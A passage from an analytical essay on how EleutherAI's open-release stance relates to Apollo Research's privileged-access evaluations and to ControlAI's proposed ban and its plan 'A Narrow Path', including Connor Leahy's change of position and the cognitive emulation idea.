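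EleutherAI wanted access for people with few resources, especially academics, whereas Apollo wants it for a small number of trained assessors, who would study the material in private and publish their conclusions. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from a trick that someone could pass on in a sentence. A company can protect its data by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them, but it has to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect the trick. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring snapshots, so that a company risks less while both sides learn how to do the work.

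Other researchers can't check this kind of assessment by repeating it. Anyone with a suitable processor could repeat much of the 2023 study of sparse autoencoders, because the Pythia models were public. If Apollo makes a mistake at OpenAI, only OpenAI or another assessor that OpenAI gives access to could find it.

However, EleutherAI's openness could not have given Apollo the access it needs, because EleutherAI's members opened up models behind the frontier while companies kept control of the most advanced ones. Publishing the weights of those advanced models for Apollo to examine would also give them to everyone else, including the people Apollo's secrecy policy is meant to keep dangerous findings from. For frontier models, Apollo's privileged access substitutes for public openness, and the technical reason for both is the same.

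The idea of replacing open release with privileged access probably did not come from EleutherAI. No founder of EleutherAI was on Apollo's starting team, and Conjecture, which connected the two, withheld its own models by default. Apollo's founders could have drawn the idea from several other sources. METR's staff, then at ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, two months before Apollo's launch. In June, Conjecture's critics wrote that EleutherAI should have considered giving vetted researchers early access instead of releasing models to everyone at once.

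ControlAI's draft British bill would give state inspectors the same kind of access. Governments have long inspected dangerous industries this way, and Miotti took his model from nuclear safety, so the provision need not have come from EleutherAI either.

### EleutherAI's openness and ControlAI's ban

Leahy helped start a group that gave away language models, and he now campaigns for a law that would send people to prison for building superintelligence. Comparing the two positions in numbers makes the change look smaller than a complete reversal.

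EleutherAI gave a quadrillion parameters as an example of a model too large to release. By the usual estimate of compute, a model of that size would reach ControlAI's original cap of 10²⁴ operations after training on about 170 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 trained on. A replica of GPT-3, the largest model EleutherAI had hoped to build, would have used about a third of the cap. EleutherAI and the ControlAI of 2023 would thus have taken similar positions on both models, except that a developer under the cap might have needed to prove its model safe first.

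EleutherAI and ControlAI disagree about models that exceed ControlAI's cap but are no longer unprecedented. EleutherAI's limit applied only to unprecedented models, so it moved with the frontier. After OpenAI released GPT-4, EleutherAI's reasoning would have allowed a replica if no catastrophe had followed. ControlAI's cap was fixed, and GPT-4 exceeded it by a factor of about twenty.

In 2019, before EleutherAI was founded, Leahy held back the largest version of his GPT-2 replica until a week after OpenAI had released its own, though he had already published its training code. In 2022, while at Conjecture, he wrote that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. His record on release is therefore more consistent than his critics suggested, at least for finished models. He seems to have asked each time what a release would add to what other people already had.

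His view of what governments and companies could do changed much more. He told VentureBeat that convincing machine-made content would inevitably get cheaper, whether or not EleutherAI released a model. EleutherAI's case for release also assumed that little could stop well-funded groups from building such systems, so it made sense to help everyone else study them. That case is much weaker if governments can stop those groups by controlling a few companies and their chips, and a ban then becomes worth arguing for. Conjecture's founders moved towards this view in November 2022, when they decided that coordination was not hopeless after all.

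ControlAI's position on restricting development therefore follows from Leahy's change of mind, and it reverses EleutherAI's premise. EleutherAI kept that premise. Its mission statement still includes making sure that the study of these models "is not restricted to a handful of companies", and Biderman defended open models before the US Senate after Leahy had come to favour secrecy.

Leahy's reversal explains his own position better than it explains ControlAI's. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, was not a founder of EleutherAI and had no record there to reverse. PauseAI was demanding a halt before ControlAI existed, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. ControlAI would probably have arrived at its main demand without Leahy, but it would have lacked an unusually persuasive advocate.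 Because he used to build open models, he is hard to dismiss as someone who fears technology in general.

### Cognitive emulation in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan of October 2024, would require developers to justify in advance what a system will be unable to do, and it anticipates engineering methods that make AI safe by design. In February 2023, Conjecture had described the aim of cognitive emulation as "predictably boundable systems". Miotti, who was working at Conjecture around that time, links the two texts. Later in 2023 he co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, which named cognitive emulation as an example of a safer design that could not compete with larger ordinary networks.

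The phrase "safe by design" is weak evidence, because many people wanted AI to be safe by design. In May 2024 a group that included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed building AI systems with quantitative guarantees of safety, and neither man came from Conjecture. The demand for known limits is closer to Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal, but that proposal also required the system to reason in human-like steps that a user could read and correct.

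A developer can know the limits of a system's abilities without understanding how it reasons, and vice versa. Suppose a company builds a system to check contracts and shows convincingly that it cannot write malicious software or operate other computers. The system could satisfy the rule in *A Narrow Path* even if nobody understood how it compared two clauses. Another system might explain every step in plain language and still be able to learn almost any task. It would break the rule because the developer could not say in advance where its abilities ended.

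*A Narrow Path* therefore keeps boundedness but mostly drops human-like reasoning. ControlAI also turned Conjecture's research programme into a requirement that other people would have to meet. This helps regulators, who can leave the choice of method to engineers, and it may have been unavoidable, since Conjecture kept most of its method secret and never showed publicly that it worked. But it makes no progress beyond Conjecture's work on the hardest technical question, how to establish the limits of a powerful system.

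By 2026 ControlAI had moved further from the original idea. Its draft British bill relies mainly on a list of dangerous skills that inspectors can test for, such as breaking into computers. A system without those skills could be as opaque as any that Conjecture had called "Magical".
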